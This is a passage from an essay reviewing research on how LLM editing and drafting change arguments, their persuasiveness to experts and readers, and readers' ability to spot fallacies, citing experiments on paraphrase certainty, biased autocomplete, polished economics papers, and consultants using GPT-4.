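Even when asked only to paraphrase a scientific finding, the models changed how certain it sounded in 38% to 64% of outputs. Across the rewriting tasks, most of the models raised certainty 1.5 to 2 times as often as they lowered it. In one example, a radiologist had listed a lung disease as one possible explanation for a feature of a chest X-ray, and the paraphrase gave it as the explanation. Repeated paraphrasing raised the certainty of more medical sentences, from 20% after one paraphrase to 40% after five for Claude Haiku 4.5. Better instructions reduced the changes but didn't eliminate them.

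Other requests can instead weaken an argument's claims. In *Defensive Writing in GPT Models*, Liao, Huang and colleagues (2026) had 12 models revise 77 paragraphs from computer science papers that predate ChatGPT. When the request was only for polish, no model's revisions contained more unsupported qualifications than the originals. When asked for a paragraph that would hold up under peer review, GPT-6 Astra softened 38% of the original claims and retracted another 8%. It retracted claims just as often when asked for scientific accuracy with no mention of reviewers.

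Two doctoral students checked GPT-6 Astra's changes against the full papers, which the model had not seen. They found that most of the retractions corrected overstated claims or explanations, but most of the added qualifications were of no use to a careful reader.

The two studies are compatible, since an LLM can drop an author's "may" without adding any qualifications. They used different models and kinds of text, but together they suggest that the effect of AI editing depends heavily on the instruction. An LLM asked to polish the scales memo might call Poland "our strongest market" more firmly than the manager did. If he asked it to make the memo stand up to the board's objections, it might add that three shops can't establish this. The second version would be a better argument, but it would no longer make the case he wanted.

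### Different reasons, or only more impressive ones?

For *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026) asked 100 people to write an essay on whether money leads to happiness, and let a randomly chosen 55 use an LLM however they liked. Of these, 28 used it lightly or not at all, and their essays resembled those of people without access. The other 27 had it generate much of their text. The share of essays that took no side was 69% higher among these heavy users than in the group without access. Heavy users described their essays as less creative and less in their own voice, but were about as satisfied with them.

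The heavy users' essays also argued more from statistics and expert opinion, while people without an LLM argued more from personal experience. Some of these differences may have come from the participants rather than the LLM. Abdulhai and colleagues assigned access at random, but participants chose how much to use it, and someone with no firm view on money and happiness may be more inclined to let an LLM write the essay.

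A second part of the study avoids this problem. It used 86 student essays about self-driving cars from 2021, before ChatGPT existed, together with experts' feedback and the students' own revisions. Abdulhai and colleagues gave three LLMs the same first drafts and feedback, then compared the LLMs' edits with the students'. They converted each essay into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. By this measure, the students made small changes in various directions, while the LLMs made larger changes that all went in much the same direction, even when told to make minimal edits or correct only the grammar.

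Such numbers can also reflect style, so a large shift doesn't prove that an argument has changed. The examples are better evidence. One student wrote that since the perks of self-driving cars "do not outweigh the persistent cons", perhaps America was not ready for them. Grammar correction is supposed to be the safest kind of AI help, but an LLM told to fix the grammar wrote that the drawbacks do not outweigh the benefits, and that America is not ready until it can introduce the cars efficiently. The edit deleted "perhaps", added a condition to the conclusion and reversed the premise, which now counts against the conclusion it had supported.

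Another student's essay began with the arguments on both sides, then favoured the cars. The objections included a learning curve, losses to other parts of the economy and situations in which the cars could not make a decision. A general revision kept the benefits in detail but reduced the objections to a remark that the technology was imperfect and needed development and regulation. Readers of the revised version have fewer specific objections to weigh against the conclusion.

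Statistics and expert opinion can be better reasons than personal experience. A good survey, for example, is better evidence of how money affects happiness than one person's life, which is a very small sample. But the figures have to be genuine and relevant, and Abdulhai and colleagues classified essays only by the type of argument they used. They found that LLM-edited essays sound more analytical by counting words associated with formal, logical thinking, which a writer can use without reasoning well. The edits also increased the use of both positive and negative emotional words, so the essays did not simply become more dispassionate.

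Personal experience also helps a critical reader because its limits are obvious, as with the manager's three shops. The shift towards statistics and experts changes the kind of reason given, but researchers can't count it as a gain in argument quality until they check the added evidence.

### What happens to clues about the author?

Readers also use wording to judge the person behind an argument. Chen and Chen (2026), in *LLM Polishing as Dynamic Range Compression of Social Signals*, tested which of the clues in wording survive AI polishing. They had four small open models polish tweets, online comments and other short texts that people had already rated for qualities such as toxicity and politeness. They then trained other models to estimate each quality from human writing, and measured how well the estimates still matched the human ratings after polishing.

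Polishing reduced the differences in hostility between messages. For example, "some drunk moron will start another one soon" became a prediction that another incident was only a matter of time. After Llama-3.1-8B polished the messages, models that estimate traits such as toxicity from text kept only 42% of their original accuracy for toxicity and 67% for politeness, but at least 95% for irony, empathy, general sentiment and topic. Losses were much smaller with Qwen3-14B, which changed 10% of the wording instead of 36% and preserved 94% of the accuracy for toxicity. Retraining the estimating models on polished text recovered 39% of the accuracy lost with Llama-3.1-8B, so most of the differences in toxicity were probably gone from the text.

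This study did not measure argument quality, and its readers were models. An angry author can have a sound argument, and removing the insults may help people consider it fairly. But anger can also be a reason to examine an argument more closely. A director reading a calm memo recommending that the firm drop a supplier might want to know that its author is furious with the supplier.

### The author as first reader

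The author is the first reader of AI-assisted text, and it may change her mind. *Writing with AI help can shift your opinions* (Waldron, 2023) describes an experiment in which more than 1,500 people wrote about whether social media is good for society. Those whose assistant was biased towards one answer were twice as likely to write a paragraph agreeing with that answer as those who wrote without AI.

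Williams-Ceci and colleagues followed this up in 2026 with two more experiments, which Dolan (2026) describes in *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics*. In the first, 1,485 people wrote about standardised testing in education. Some wrote unaided. Others had an LLM autocomplete that suggested text in favour of testing, which they could accept by pressing a key. A third group read a list of the LLM's arguments before writing. On a five-point scale, the autocomplete group ended up nearly half a point closer to the LLM's position than those who wrote unaided. The list had a weaker effect, so the arguments alone can't explain the whole shift.

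In the second experiment, 1,097 people wrote about the death penalty, voting rights for felons, genetically modified organisms or fracking. The researchers had recorded their views weeks earlier, so they could measure how each person's opinion changed. In an example from Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*, a participant typed "In my view" and the assistant suggested that the death penalty should be illegal because it violates the constitutional ban on cruel and unusual punishment. People with biased suggestions again moved towards the position the suggestions favoured, while those without them did not.

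Views shifted even among people who accepted none of the suggested text. About three-quarters of those who received suggestions called them reasonable and balanced, and most denied that the assistant had influenced them. Telling participants about the bias, either before they wrote or straight afterwards, did not reduce the shift. Mor Naaman, one of the researchers, told Scientific American that "nothing helped" (*AI autocomplete doesn’t just change how you write*). General warnings had also failed to reduce the effect of repetition in the research that Ye and colleagues pooled.

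The researchers had deliberately made these assistants one-sided, and participants were composing essays rather than correcting finished ones, so an ordinary request for polish may have much less influence. The experiments also measured opinions shortly after writing, so they can't show whether the change lasts or whether people became worse at telling sound arguments from weak ones. Given these results, it is still risky to rely on an author to catch whatever an LLM has added to her case, since she may come to agree with it without noticing.

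### Does delegating the first draft weaken judgement?

*Writing Is Not Thinking* (Fourie, 2026) uses economic models to argue that AI help can improve a text while making its author a worse judge. Fourie distinguishes putting a finished thought into good English from the earlier work of finding words for the problem. His example is a historian with an awkward document that only an unfamiliar theory can explain. If she asks an LLM for a draft before writing her own account, she will probably get a clear version of the familiar theory. She can still reject it, but she now has a presentable text to compare everything with.

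Fourie expects three things to follow:

- She will overrate later versions that resemble the first draft, especially if she is unsure of her own view.
- She will stop revising too early, because a passable text already exists and replacing it takes effort now for a benefit later.
- She will miss practice at framing problems, which is part of how scholars learn to judge arguments.

As evidence for the loss of practice, Fourie cites a field experiment by Bastani and colleagues with almost a thousand secondary-school mathematics students. Students with access to GPT-4 performed 48% better than those without it. When the researchers took it away, these students scored 17% lower than students who had never had access. A version that gave guidance instead of answers largely avoided this loss. Mathematics exercises differ greatly from scholarly writing, and Fourie acknowledges that nobody has directly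 tested whether a generated first draft distorts scholars' choices or makes them stop early.

He also sets out the opposing case, that cheap drafting lets authors try more versions of an argument:

Versions tested = total hours ÷ (hours to write one + hours to check one)

Suppose an author has 40 hours, and each serious reformulation of her argument takes seven hours to write and one to check. She can try five. If an LLM cuts the writing to one hour, she can try 20 and keep the best. If quality is spread evenly between 0 and 100 and she always recognises the best version, the best of five would score about 83 on average, and the best of 20 about 95. Even if writing took no time, she could check only 40 versions, and the best would average about 98.

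The gain depends on her checking every version properly and on the versions being different. Drafts from one LLM tend to resemble each other, so 20 of them are worth less than 20 independent attempts. And if she favours whatever resembles the first draft, extra versions may only refine an explanation she should have abandoned. Fourie's two arguments therefore conflict most when an author is least sure what she thinks. Someone who has already worked out her case in a second language can gain a lot from help with her English, with little risk to her judgement.

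Fourie suggests that authors write their own account before using the LLM. Naaman told Science News that he does this too, so that he knows the original idea was his. This is a sensible precaution, but Fourie notes that in a related experiment on persuasive stories, reasoning privately before hearing the story did little to protect people.

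## Does better writing raise experts' ratings when the substance is no better?

Two randomised experiments suggest that presentation sways experts. In one, economists rated papers somewhat higher when professional editors had improved the writing. In the other, management consultants who used GPT-4 recommended the right course less often than colleagues without it, but graders found the GPT-4 users' work more coherent and persuasive.

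### Thirty papers in two versions

People who write well may also do better research, so comparing well-written papers with badly written ones can't show whether the writing itself raises ratings. The correlation between writing style and success can also reverse. *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models* (2026) found that more complex writing was associated with more publication success for human-written manuscripts but less for LLM-assisted ones. In *Writing matters*, Feld, Lines and Ross (2023) held the research constant by showing experts edited and unedited versions of the same papers.

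They collected 30 economics papers from 22 PhD students at New Zealand universities, who got free editing in return. Only four of the students were native English speakers, and no journal had accepted any of the papers. Two professional editors together spent about six hours on each paper. The first improved its structure, for instance by rearranging the introduction, and the second worked on sentences and words. Both had instructions not to change the content, and the students checked that the edits had preserved their meaning.

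Thirty economists then judged ten papers each, five in the original version and five in the edited version. Nobody saw both versions of a paper. All the economists had PhDs and had refereed papers, and four were journal editors. They didn't know anyone had edited the papers, and only six guessed afterwards that the study was about writing. A separate group of 18 writing experts, such as copywriters and technical writers, judged the prose.

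The writing experts rated the edited papers 0.60 standard deviations better written than the originals, or 1.2 points on a scale from 0 to 10. The economists rated the edited papers' overall quality 0.20 standard deviations higher, or 0.4 points. Their estimated chance of accepting a paper for a general economics conference was 59% for the originals and 8.4 percentage points higher for the edited versions. Their estimate of a paper's chance of appearing in a good journal rose by 4.1 points, from 33%. They also said they were about 5 points less likely to reject an edited paper without sending it to referees, but that difference could be due to chance.

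For comparison, Feld and colleagues cite research on one economics journal, where having once been an editor's colleague raised an author's chance of getting past the editorial desk by 3.7 points. Six hours of editing seems to help at least as much. But the economists in the experiment only moved a slider to show how likely they would be to accept a paper. They didn't have to choose between papers, and their answers had no consequences.

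Two of the three researchers work for the firm that did the editing, and Feld sometimes freelances as an editor. They registered their plan in advance, which limited their freedom to pick favourable results. An older experiment had the opposite result. In 1980 Armstrong rewrote the conclusions of four management papers, and experts thought less of the papers with the clearer versions. Feld and colleagues have the better evidence, because they used more papers and had each one professionally edited in full rather than changing a single section, but the conflicting results are a reason not to assume that their estimate holds for all expert judgements.

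### Were the economists wrong to prefer the clearer papers?

The economists rated "overall" quality, which is broader than argument quality. Feld and colleagues consider good writing an important part of a paper's quality because it helps other scientists and the public understand the ideas. They mention an experiment in which undergraduates understood abstracts better after someone had improved the writing. Conference organizers have good reason to care about clear writing, since an audience gains little from a talk it can't follow. But someone deciding whether to base a policy on a paper needs to know whether the data support the conclusion, and editing the introduction doesn't change whether they do.

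Clear writing could also have helped the economists judge the quality of the research. They spent a median of 4.5 minutes on each paper, and their instructions suggested reading the abstract and introduction and skimming the rest. In so little time, a confusing introduction can keep a reader from seeing whether a method is sound. If editing had only made the research easier to judge, ratings should have risen for the good papers and fallen for the bad ones, with no particular reason for the average to rise. The average did rise, so the economists probably either valued clarity for its own sake or marked papers down when they couldn't follow them.

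Feld and colleagues had no independent measure of how sound each paper was, so they couldn't check whether editing made the economists more lenient or worse at telling strong research from weak.

The researchers divided the papers by how well the students had written them. Editing raised the economists' ratings of the 15 worst-written papers by 0.29 standard deviations and their chance of acceptance by 11 percentage points. For the other 15, the gains were 0.12 standard deviations and 6 percentage points, small enough to be due to chance. The difference between the two halves could also be due to chance, though it would make sense for badly written papers to benefit most.

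The economists' ratings of the writing itself are more puzzling, because they rose by only 0.20 standard deviations, a third of the improvement that the writing experts saw. Editing raised the economists' opinion of the papers about as much as it raised their opinion of the prose. Schwarz's theory would explain this if the economists found the edited papers easier to read, didn't realize that the writing was the cause, and took the ease as a sign of good research. Both estimates are imprecise, though, and the economists may instead have paid little attention to the question about writing, which came last.

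The editors also did more than smooth sentences. They aimed for an introduction with separate paragraphs on the motivation, approach, results and contribution, and they removed hedges that seemed unnecessary, such as "fairly" and "I would argue". Stating the contribution helps a reader judge the paper, while making a firmer claim on the same evidence slightly weakens the argument. Neither change alters the data or statistics, but the experiment measured the effect of thorough editing as a whole, so we can't tell how much of it came from smoother sentences.

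### Does polish from an LLM impress experts as much?

Professional editors and LLMs improve prose in different ways. Feld's editors preferred "use" to "utilize" and lowered the introductions' average Flesch–Kincaid grade from 15.3 to 14.7, whereas LLMs tend to raise it. LLM editing might therefore impress experts less, or for other reasons.

The closest test of LLM polish alone is Miletić and Falk's *What Are LLMs Doing to Scientific Communication?* (2026). They asked colleagues and students what prompts they used to improve their writing with an LLM, and settled on ten, such as "Please polish the following text". They then had GPT-3.5, the model behind the first version of ChatGPT, rewrite 3,000 passages from computational linguistics papers, using one of the ten prompts for each. Twenty researchers in the field compared 200 of the rewrites with the originals.

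The experts found the polished passages clearer but hardly more trustworthy. On their scale, 0 meant no preference and 2 meant a strong preference for the rewrite. The average was 0.44 for clarity and 0.25 for how exciting the passage was to read. It was only 0.08 for trustworthiness, which covered how clearly, reliably and credibly a passage presented its arguments, and that small preference could be due to chance.

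This looks more reassuring than the economists' ratings, but the experts saw both versions side by side. They could tell that the passages made much the same argument and differed mainly in wording, so they could discount the ease of reading. Most readers, such as a director reading a polished memo, have no rough version to compare it with. GPT-3.5 also often removed references when asked to improve a text, which may have made the experts trust its versions less. Miletić and Falk collected only two judgements per pair, and they chose from the pairs whose versions differed most, in meaning as well as style.

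Hazra, Majumder and colleagues (2025) studied AI drafting instead of polishing in *Accepted with Minor Revisions*, but kept the underlying research the same. They had GPT-4o write new abstracts for 45 published computer science papers, using extracts from each paper. Then they asked 297 people with a background in the subject to edit either the original or the AI abstract, with a bonus if reviewers accepted the result. Three reviewers compared each edited abstract with the original and judged whether it did justice to the research. Their decisions did not depend on whether a human or an LLM had written the first draft.

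The human abstracts came from papers at leading conferences, so most were probably well written. If editing mainly helps bad writing, as it may have in Feld and colleagues' study, an LLM had little room to improve on them. The reviewers could also see the original, and were judging whether the abstract was faithful to the research, not whether the research was good. The experiment is therefore a weak test of whether AI prose can make poor research look better.

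Experts may also distinguish prose from substance more easily when they have to rate the two separately. In *Harnessing GPT for Enhanced Academic Writing*, Ratkovic, Gschwend and colleagues (2025) gathered 22 early-career social scientists for three days to improve their draft papers, and gave a randomly chosen group of them access to GPT-4. Experts rated each paper before and after. The GPT-4 group's ratings improved more for clarity and coherence, but not detectably more for originality, rigour, depth of analysis or use of the literature.

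Wendering, Ratkovic and colleagues (2025) explain in *Lessons from an AI-Sprint* that participants could have the AI draft whole sections, so it is somewhat surprising that the other ratings didn't change. Perhaps the experts didn't let clear prose raise their ratings of other qualities. But 22 people are too few to rule out a fairly large effect on ratings of rigour or depth. Wendering and colleagues also describe the models as already outdated in 2025, and the models in the other two studies were too.

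### A note that recommends the wrong brand

None of these researchers knew whether the arguments their experts judged were right, but Dell'Acqua, McFowland and colleagues (2026) used a business case with a known answer in *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier*. They ran their experiment in 2023 with 758 management consultants at Boston Consulting Group. About half did tasks that suited GPT-4, then the most capable model available. The other 373 worked on the business case, which the researchers and the firm had designed to be too hard for GPT-4.

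The case was about Kleding, a hypothetical clothing company with one brand for men, one for women and one for children. The consultants had up to an hour to write its chief executive a note of 500 to 750 words. They had to say which brand the company should invest in to increase its revenue, give their reasons, and suggest ways to improve that brand. They had a spreadsheet of financial data and interviews with people inside the company to use as evidence.

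The designers built a correct answer into this case, whereas a real company might never find out which brand would have been the best choice. They started with the kind of case the firm gives job applicants, and arranged the evidence so that the spreadsheet seemed complete but details in the case's interviews changed what a careful reader would conclude. They tested several versions to make sure that consultants could solve the case and that GPT-4 would struggle without a good deal of guidance. Consultants from the firm later marked each recommendation as right or wrong.

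Other graders rated how coherent and persuasive each note was, on a scale from 1 to 10. Each note got one rating from a consultant who had not taken part and one from a business student with grading experience, and the researchers averaged the two. These graders did not know which brand was correct.

The researchers had randomly assigned the consultants to work without AI, with GPT-4, or with GPT-4 and a short introduction to writing prompts:

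| | No AI | GPT-4 | GPT-4 and introduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notes recommending the right brand | 84.5% | 70.6% | 60.0% |
| Average rating of all notes | 5.86 | 6.90 | 7.33 |
| Average rating of right notes | 5.95 | about 6.7 | about 7.4 |
| Average rating of wrong notes | 5.33 | about 7.1 | about 6.8 |

The approximate figures add the estimated effect of AI to the average rating without it.

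Consultants with GPT-4 were less likely to find the right brand than those without AI. Those who also had an introduction to prompting may have done worst, though the difference between the two AI groups could be due to chance. Consultants took 38 minutes on average without AI, 31 with GPT-4, and 26 with GPT-4 and the introduction. Dell'Acqua and colleagues think the consultants relied too much on the model, a risk made worse by how persuasive its output can be.

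Their notes still got higher ratings. Among the notes that recommended the wrong brand, help from GPT-4 raised the rating by about 1.8 points, or by about 1.4 with the introduction. Wrong notes written with AI scored around 7, about a point more than right notes written without it, so a chief executive who went with the more persuasive of two such notes would often have chosen the wrong brand.

The ratings were a poor guide to correctness even without AI. Right notes scored only 0.6 points higher than wrong ones, while individual ratings typically differed from the average by about 2 points. If the ratings of right and wrong notes form bell curves of equal width, a randomly chosen right note would outscore a randomly chosen wrong one about 58% of the time. The ratings showed so little ability to tell right notes from wrong ones that the graders could hardly have lost much of it.

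### How much of the higher rating did the wrong notes deserve?

It is tempting to conclude that GPT-4's prose fooled the graders. The experiment doesn't quite show this.

GPT-4 could supply content as well as wording, by finding figures to support a choice, anticipating objections and proposing a marketing plan. Graders were instructed to reward such content, with top marks for suggested actions that fitted the strategy, rested on sound business reasoning and came with an elaborate description of how to carry them out. A note that recommended the wrong brand could still contain good ideas for improving it, in which case part of the higher rating would be fair. This may help explain why the effect was larger than in the economists' experiment. GPT-4 raised ratings by about 0.5 to 0.7 standard deviations (based on the spread of ratings without AI), compared with 0.2 for human editing of papers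 whose content stayed the same.

In the other half of the experiment, 385 consultants developed an idea for a new shoe, and GPT-4 raised the ratings of their answers by about a third. Fewer language errors seem to explain little of that increase. A grammar checker found no errors in about 73% of the answers written with GPT-4, compared with 50% of those written without it, but the effect of AI on the ratings hardly changed when the researchers took the number of errors into account. The graders could still have been responding to style, organisation or better ideas.

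The comparison among wrong notes is also flawed because different sorts of consultants chose the wrong brand with and without AI. Without AI, only 20 of the 129 consultants did so, and they may have been less able or less careful than their colleagues. With AI, 85 of 244 did, and many of them would probably have chosen correctly on their own. If those people also write better notes, the wrong notes in the AI groups would have scored higher even if GPT-4 had not improved them.

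A rough calculation suggests that this explains only a small part of the difference. Suppose that everyone who would have chosen the wrong brand alone also did so with AI, and that GPT-4 caused the other errors. Of every 100 consultants with AI, about 35 chose the wrong brand, including 15 or 16 who would have done so anyway. If notes from those 15 or 16 were rated 5.33 and notes from the other 19 were rated 5.95, the average would be about 5.7. That is a rise of less than 0.4 points, far short of the estimated 1.4 to 1.8. The researchers also adjusted for each consultant's rating on an earlier task without AI, which should remove some of that rise.

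Chance is a bigger worry, because the group without AI had only 20 wrong notes. The true effect among wrong notes could be anything from almost nothing to about three points. The figures for all 373 consultants are much more certain, and don't depend on comparing people who made the same mistake. Random assignment made the groups similar at the start, and the groups with GPT-4 gave fewer right answers but received higher ratings. This shows that the same help can lower correctness and raise persuasiveness.

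The graders were asked to rate the clarity, persuasiveness and coherence of the reasoning without knowing the answer, so giving a high mark to a well-presented wrong note was not a mistake. To find out whether good presentation hides the error, researchers would have to give readers the spreadsheet and the interviews along with the note, and ask them whether the recommendation was right. Some of those readers would surely notice a quotation that didn't fit. Until someone tries this, the experiment is better evidence about people who judge a recommendation by the case made for it than about people who check the evidence themselves.

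Many decision-makers judge a written argument without seeing much of the evidence behind it. A chief executive hires consultants partly so that she doesn't have to read every interview, and their well-argued note may be most of what she sees.

### Would a newer model change the result?

Several generations of models have appeared since GPT-4, and a model from 2026 may well solve the Kleding case. Dell'Acqua and colleagues expect newer models to handle more of these tasks. They measured the drop in correct answers with one model on one case, which had deliberately been made too hard for it, so the result can't be used to estimate how often AI misleads consultants today. On a similar case now, AI might well improve both the answers and the ratings.

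The finding that ratings don't always match correctness is more likely to last. GPT-4 missed what the interviews implied, but it could still help produce an orderly note with reasons, figures and a plan, and the graders rewarded that. Better models will miss fewer clues in the material they receive, but they can still go wrong when the decisive fact isn't there. For example, an LLM polishing the scales memo can't determine from the memo whether shops in other countries want to reorder, however capable it is.

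If 98% of AI-assisted notes were right, a reader would have good reason to trust them more than notes by unaided consultants, about 85% of which were right in this experiment. But if the 2% that were wrong were as well argued as the rest, the quality of the argument would do little to help her find them.

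## Do readers miss more fallacies in text that AI has rewritten?

People already miss many fallacies in text written without AI, and any harm from AI rewriting would add to those errors. In the most relevant experiment, LLM rewrites made fallacies somewhat harder to recognise, but the rewrites added emotion rather than polish. In another experiment, one line about who had written some comments changed readers' judgments of fallacies far more than the LLM rewrites did.

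### How well do people detect fallacies?

It is much easier to notice that something is wrong with an argument than to say what it is. Researchers often score both tasks with a measure called F1, which falls when readers miss fallacies and also when they see them everywhere. Suppose a collection of arguments contains 40 hasty generalisations. A reader applies that label to 50 arguments and is right about 30 of them. Her precision is 60% (30 of the 50 she labelled) and her recall is 75% (30 of the 40 she should have labelled). F1 combines the two:

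F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

Hers is 0.67, and a perfect reader's would be 1.

Helwe, Calamai and colleagues (2023) tested people on 20 texts in *MAFALDA*. Readers scored 0.75 when they only had to separate fallacious passages from the rest, 0.35 when they had to say whether a fallacy involved emotion, credibility or logic, and 0.19 when they had to pick the exact type from more than 20. The sample is very small, and readers also lost marks for picking out the wrong sentences, so the decline is more informative than the scores themselves.

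Even specialists disagree about fallacies. *CoCoLoFa* (2024) presents a collection of comments on news articles, many containing a fallacy that paid writers deliberately included with an LLM's help. Two experts hired to look for fallacies in 237 of the comments often disagreed with each other, particularly about hasty generalisations, the fallacy in the scales memo.

Agreement tends to be higher when the task is narrower. Researchers usually measure it with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when two people agree no more often than by chance and 1 when they always agree. Helwe and colleagues cite one project that looked only for personal attacks and reached a kappa of 0.79. Another covered eight kinds of fallacy and reached about 0.52.

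Some of these disagreements are legitimate. Helwe and colleagues give the example "Use disinfectants or you will get Covid-19!" One reader may take this as a sensible warning, while another, who knows that the disease does not spread through contaminated surfaces, sees an appeal to fear. Readers also differ over what an author has left unsaid, and an LLM's rewrite may spell out an assumption that the original only implied, or cut one that it stated. Because a reader whose answer differs from the official one may be justified, error rates in this field are probably a little too high.

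### Adding emotion to bad arguments

Chen, Greschner and colleagues (2025), in *Emotionally Charged, Logically Blurred*, started with 200 fallacious arguments from websites that teach people about fallacies. There were 40 each of hasty generalisations, personal attacks, appeals to popularity, circular arguments and unsupported claims about causes. Four LLMs rewrote the arguments to arouse an emotion such as fear or enjoyment while keeping the reasoning. The originals and four rewrites of each made 1,000 texts.

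The LLMs added a sentence of imagery or personal story, or replaced plain words with loaded ones. One original argument was that ferrets must make wonderful companions because more and more people keep them. An LLM added a sentence inviting readers to imagine the joy of watching ferrets dart around the room. Another original argument was that people who don't like K-pop are racist, and an LLM changed "don't like" to "hate".

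Three people judged each text. All were native English speakers with some higher education. They averaged 3.8 out of 5 on a practice quiz, where guessing would have averaged 0.8. For each text, they chose one of the five fallacies or "none", rated how convincing they found the argument, and named the emotion they felt most strongly. Chen and colleagues then took the majority answer about the fallacy.

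Readers recognised about 91% of the originals as fallacious, and 86% of the rewrites. The share they missed therefore rose by about half, from 9% to 14%. On a rough calculation, the difference is about twice its standard error, only just enough to make chance an unlikely explanation.

They also got worse at naming the fallacy. Their F1 fell from 0.563 to an average of about 0.48, a relative drop of 14.5%. The three techniques gave these results, with convincingness in standard deviations above or below the average text:

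| Version | F1 for naming the fallacy | Convincingness |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.563 | −0.03 |
| Added imagery | 0.505 | 0.01 |
| Added story | 0.468 | 0.10 |
| Loaded words | 0.473 | −0.07 |

The rewrites were only 0.04 standard deviations more convincing than the originals, which is about what the extra missed fallacies would produce. Readers found a text roughly one standard deviation more convincing when they saw no fallacy in it than when they saw one. If five more texts in every hundred pass as free of fallacies, the average should rise by about 0.05 standard deviations. The arguments were also so weak that rewriting could do little to make them convincing. Readers gave 59% of their ratings at the very bottom of the scale, so the experiment can't show how much emotion would help an argument that people found half plausible.

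### Why loaded words might hide a fallacy better than an added sentence

With three of the four LLMs, loaded words lowered readers' F1 more than either kind of added sentence did. The result was reversed with the fourth, GPT-4o mini, which is why stories look just as harmful as loaded words in the averages. Chen and colleagues also grouped the rewrites by how many words the LLM had added, and found that readers tended to do worse when it had added fewer. There were only eight groups, so this pattern could be due to chance.

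Their explanation is that readers can still inspect the original argument when a sentence is added next to it, but when loaded words are inserted into the argument itself, readers have to strip them out to see what is left. One circular argument in the collection was that being overweight shortens people's lives because it is unhealthy. After an LLM inserted "heartbreakingly" and "tragically", the claim and the reason sounded less alike, though the reason still added nothing to the claim. Differences in wording also hide the circularity in Whately's argument about free speech.

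Loaded words can also change an argument's content. Changing "dislike" to "hatred" made the claim about K-pop slightly less absurd, because hatred is closer to racism. Loaded words may also make one fallacy look like another. If a hasty generalisation now insults someone, a reader could reasonably call it a personal attack, and her F1 would fall even though she had not accepted a bad argument.

If the explanation is right, it should worry people who use LLMs to polish their writing, because polishing rewords the argument and seldom adds sentences, as Huber and Niklaus found with their largest model. But that model also made the tone more neutral, and Chen and colleagues asked for the opposite. Neutral wording might make a fallacy easier to see, so we can't assume that Chen and colleagues' result applies to polished text.

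Readers reported no particular emotion in about half of their judgments, whatever emotion the text was meant to evoke. Their F1 score was 0.28 when they felt fear, 0.34 when they felt sadness, 0.44 when they felt nothing and 0.53 when they felt enjoyment. Fear may have impaired their reasoning, as Chen and colleagues suggest. But someone who misses the flaw in a frightening argument also has more reason to be afraid, so missing the flaw could have caused the fear instead.

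It also matters whether the rewrites kept the fallacies. Two students checked a sample of rewrites from eight LLMs and four techniques, and found that 89% preserved the reasoning. Chen and colleagues then dropped the technique and the models that did worst. Nearly all the checked rewrites from the remaining models and techniques had kept the reasoning, but this subset contained fewer than 100 texts.

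A more serious limit is that the experiment included no sound arguments, so it can't show whether emotional text made readers worse at telling fallacious arguments from sound ones or only changed how readily they called any argument fallacious.

### The same comments under five labels

In *Label Over Logic?*, Nahar, Tripto and colleagues (2026) did include sound arguments. They kept every comment the same and varied only the source label, which told readers who wrote the comment.

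They gave 505 Americans 32 comments each from the collection that *CoCoLoFa* describes, half of them fallacious, on topics with little political charge. Participants rated how logically accurate the reasoning was, from 1 for "not at all" to 5 for "completely". Before starting, some read that a human had written all the comments. Others read that the author was an AI, a human with AI assistance, or an AI with human assistance, and a fifth group read nothing about the source. Chance decided who read what. In fact, humans had written all the comments with AI assistance. At the end, participants also rated how far they trusted the commenter:

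| Label | Sound comments | Fallacious comments | Gap | Trust in the commenter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.87 | 2.40 | 1.47 | 2.83 |
| AI | 3.81 | 2.53 | 1.28 | 2.93 |
| AI with human assistance | 3.88 | 2.59 | 1.29 | 3.06 |
| Human with AI assistance | 3.86 | 3.37 | 0.49 | 3.39 |
| Human | 3.77 | 3.35 | 0.42 | 3.69 |

Readers rated sound comments almost the same under every label. They rated fallacious comments nearly a full point higher when they believed a human had written them, with or without AI assistance, than when the comments had no label. The gap between the ratings of sound and fallacious comments shrank to about a third of what it was without a label.

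Ratings of sound comments did not rise under the human labels, although at around 3.8 out of 5 they had room to. The labels therefore seem to have made readers less able to tell fallacious comments from sound ones, rather than more lenient in general. However, Nahar and colleagues compared average ratings and did not calculate d′, which measures sensitivity separately from response bias. Readers were about equally confident under all four labels, so those who rated fallacies too highly did not sense that they were doing worse.

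### What readers took "human with AI assistance" to mean

After giving their ratings, participants described how they thought the comments had been written. Those who had seen "human with AI assistance" mostly imagined that AI had tidied up a person's own ideas, or, as one put it, "human opinions that have been lightly polished". Those who had seen "AI with human assistance" tended to imagine AI text that a person had guided or checked. One researcher sorted these answers into themes and no second person checked the sorting, but the answers fit the ratings well. Readers apparently judged the comments by whose ideas they were reading.

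So readers took the label to mean that AI had polished the text, and they were no stricter than when the label said "human". A director who learns that her manager used an LLM to tidy up the scales memo may likewise assume the reasoning is his and give it the same benefit of the doubt. That assumption would often be wrong, because LLMs told only to polish or correct a text sometimes change its claims.

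The experiment can't show whether polished wording itself hides fallacies, because the wording was the same for everyone.

### Why were readers without a label so strict?

Readers who saw no label gave fallacious comments the lowest ratings of all, lower even than readers who were told that the author was human. This is surprising because comments on news sites usually carry no label, and until recently almost everyone assumed that a person had written them.

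Perhaps they suspected AI. When Nahar and colleagues asked all the participants to rank the five kinds of source, 461 put undisclosed sources last, and many called them suspicious or unaccountable. But they answered after a question had drawn their attention to disclosure, so they may not have been thinking about it while they read.

The human label may also have been the one that changed how people read the comments. In 2026, being told that a person wrote something can reassure readers, and they may have responded by looking for what the commenter meant and filling gaps in the reasoning themselves. Some participants even took illogical reasoning as a sign of human authorship, which suggests that they expected people to argue badly and might have been ready to excuse it. This charity would help sound comments little, because they have fewer gaps to fill.

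Participants who saw a label naming a human as the main author also finished sooner than those who saw no label, in about 25 minutes rather than 28. If the whole difference came from time spent on the comments, they spent about six seconds less on each. This fits with less careful reading, but it doesn't explain why people who saw no label would have read more carefully.

Nahar and colleagues did not test any of these explanations. The result held when they excluded the 90 participants who misremembered their label, and random assignment makes it unlikely that the groups differed much at the start. But a full point is a very large effect for one line of instructions, and it comes from a single experiment with about 100 people per group. Other researchers need to repeat the experiment before anyone relies on the size of the effect.

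If the effect is real, it matters most for documents whose author the reader knows. A memo at work carries a colleague's name, which acts as a label, so its readers are probably closer to the lenient groups than to the strict one.

### How LLM judges compared

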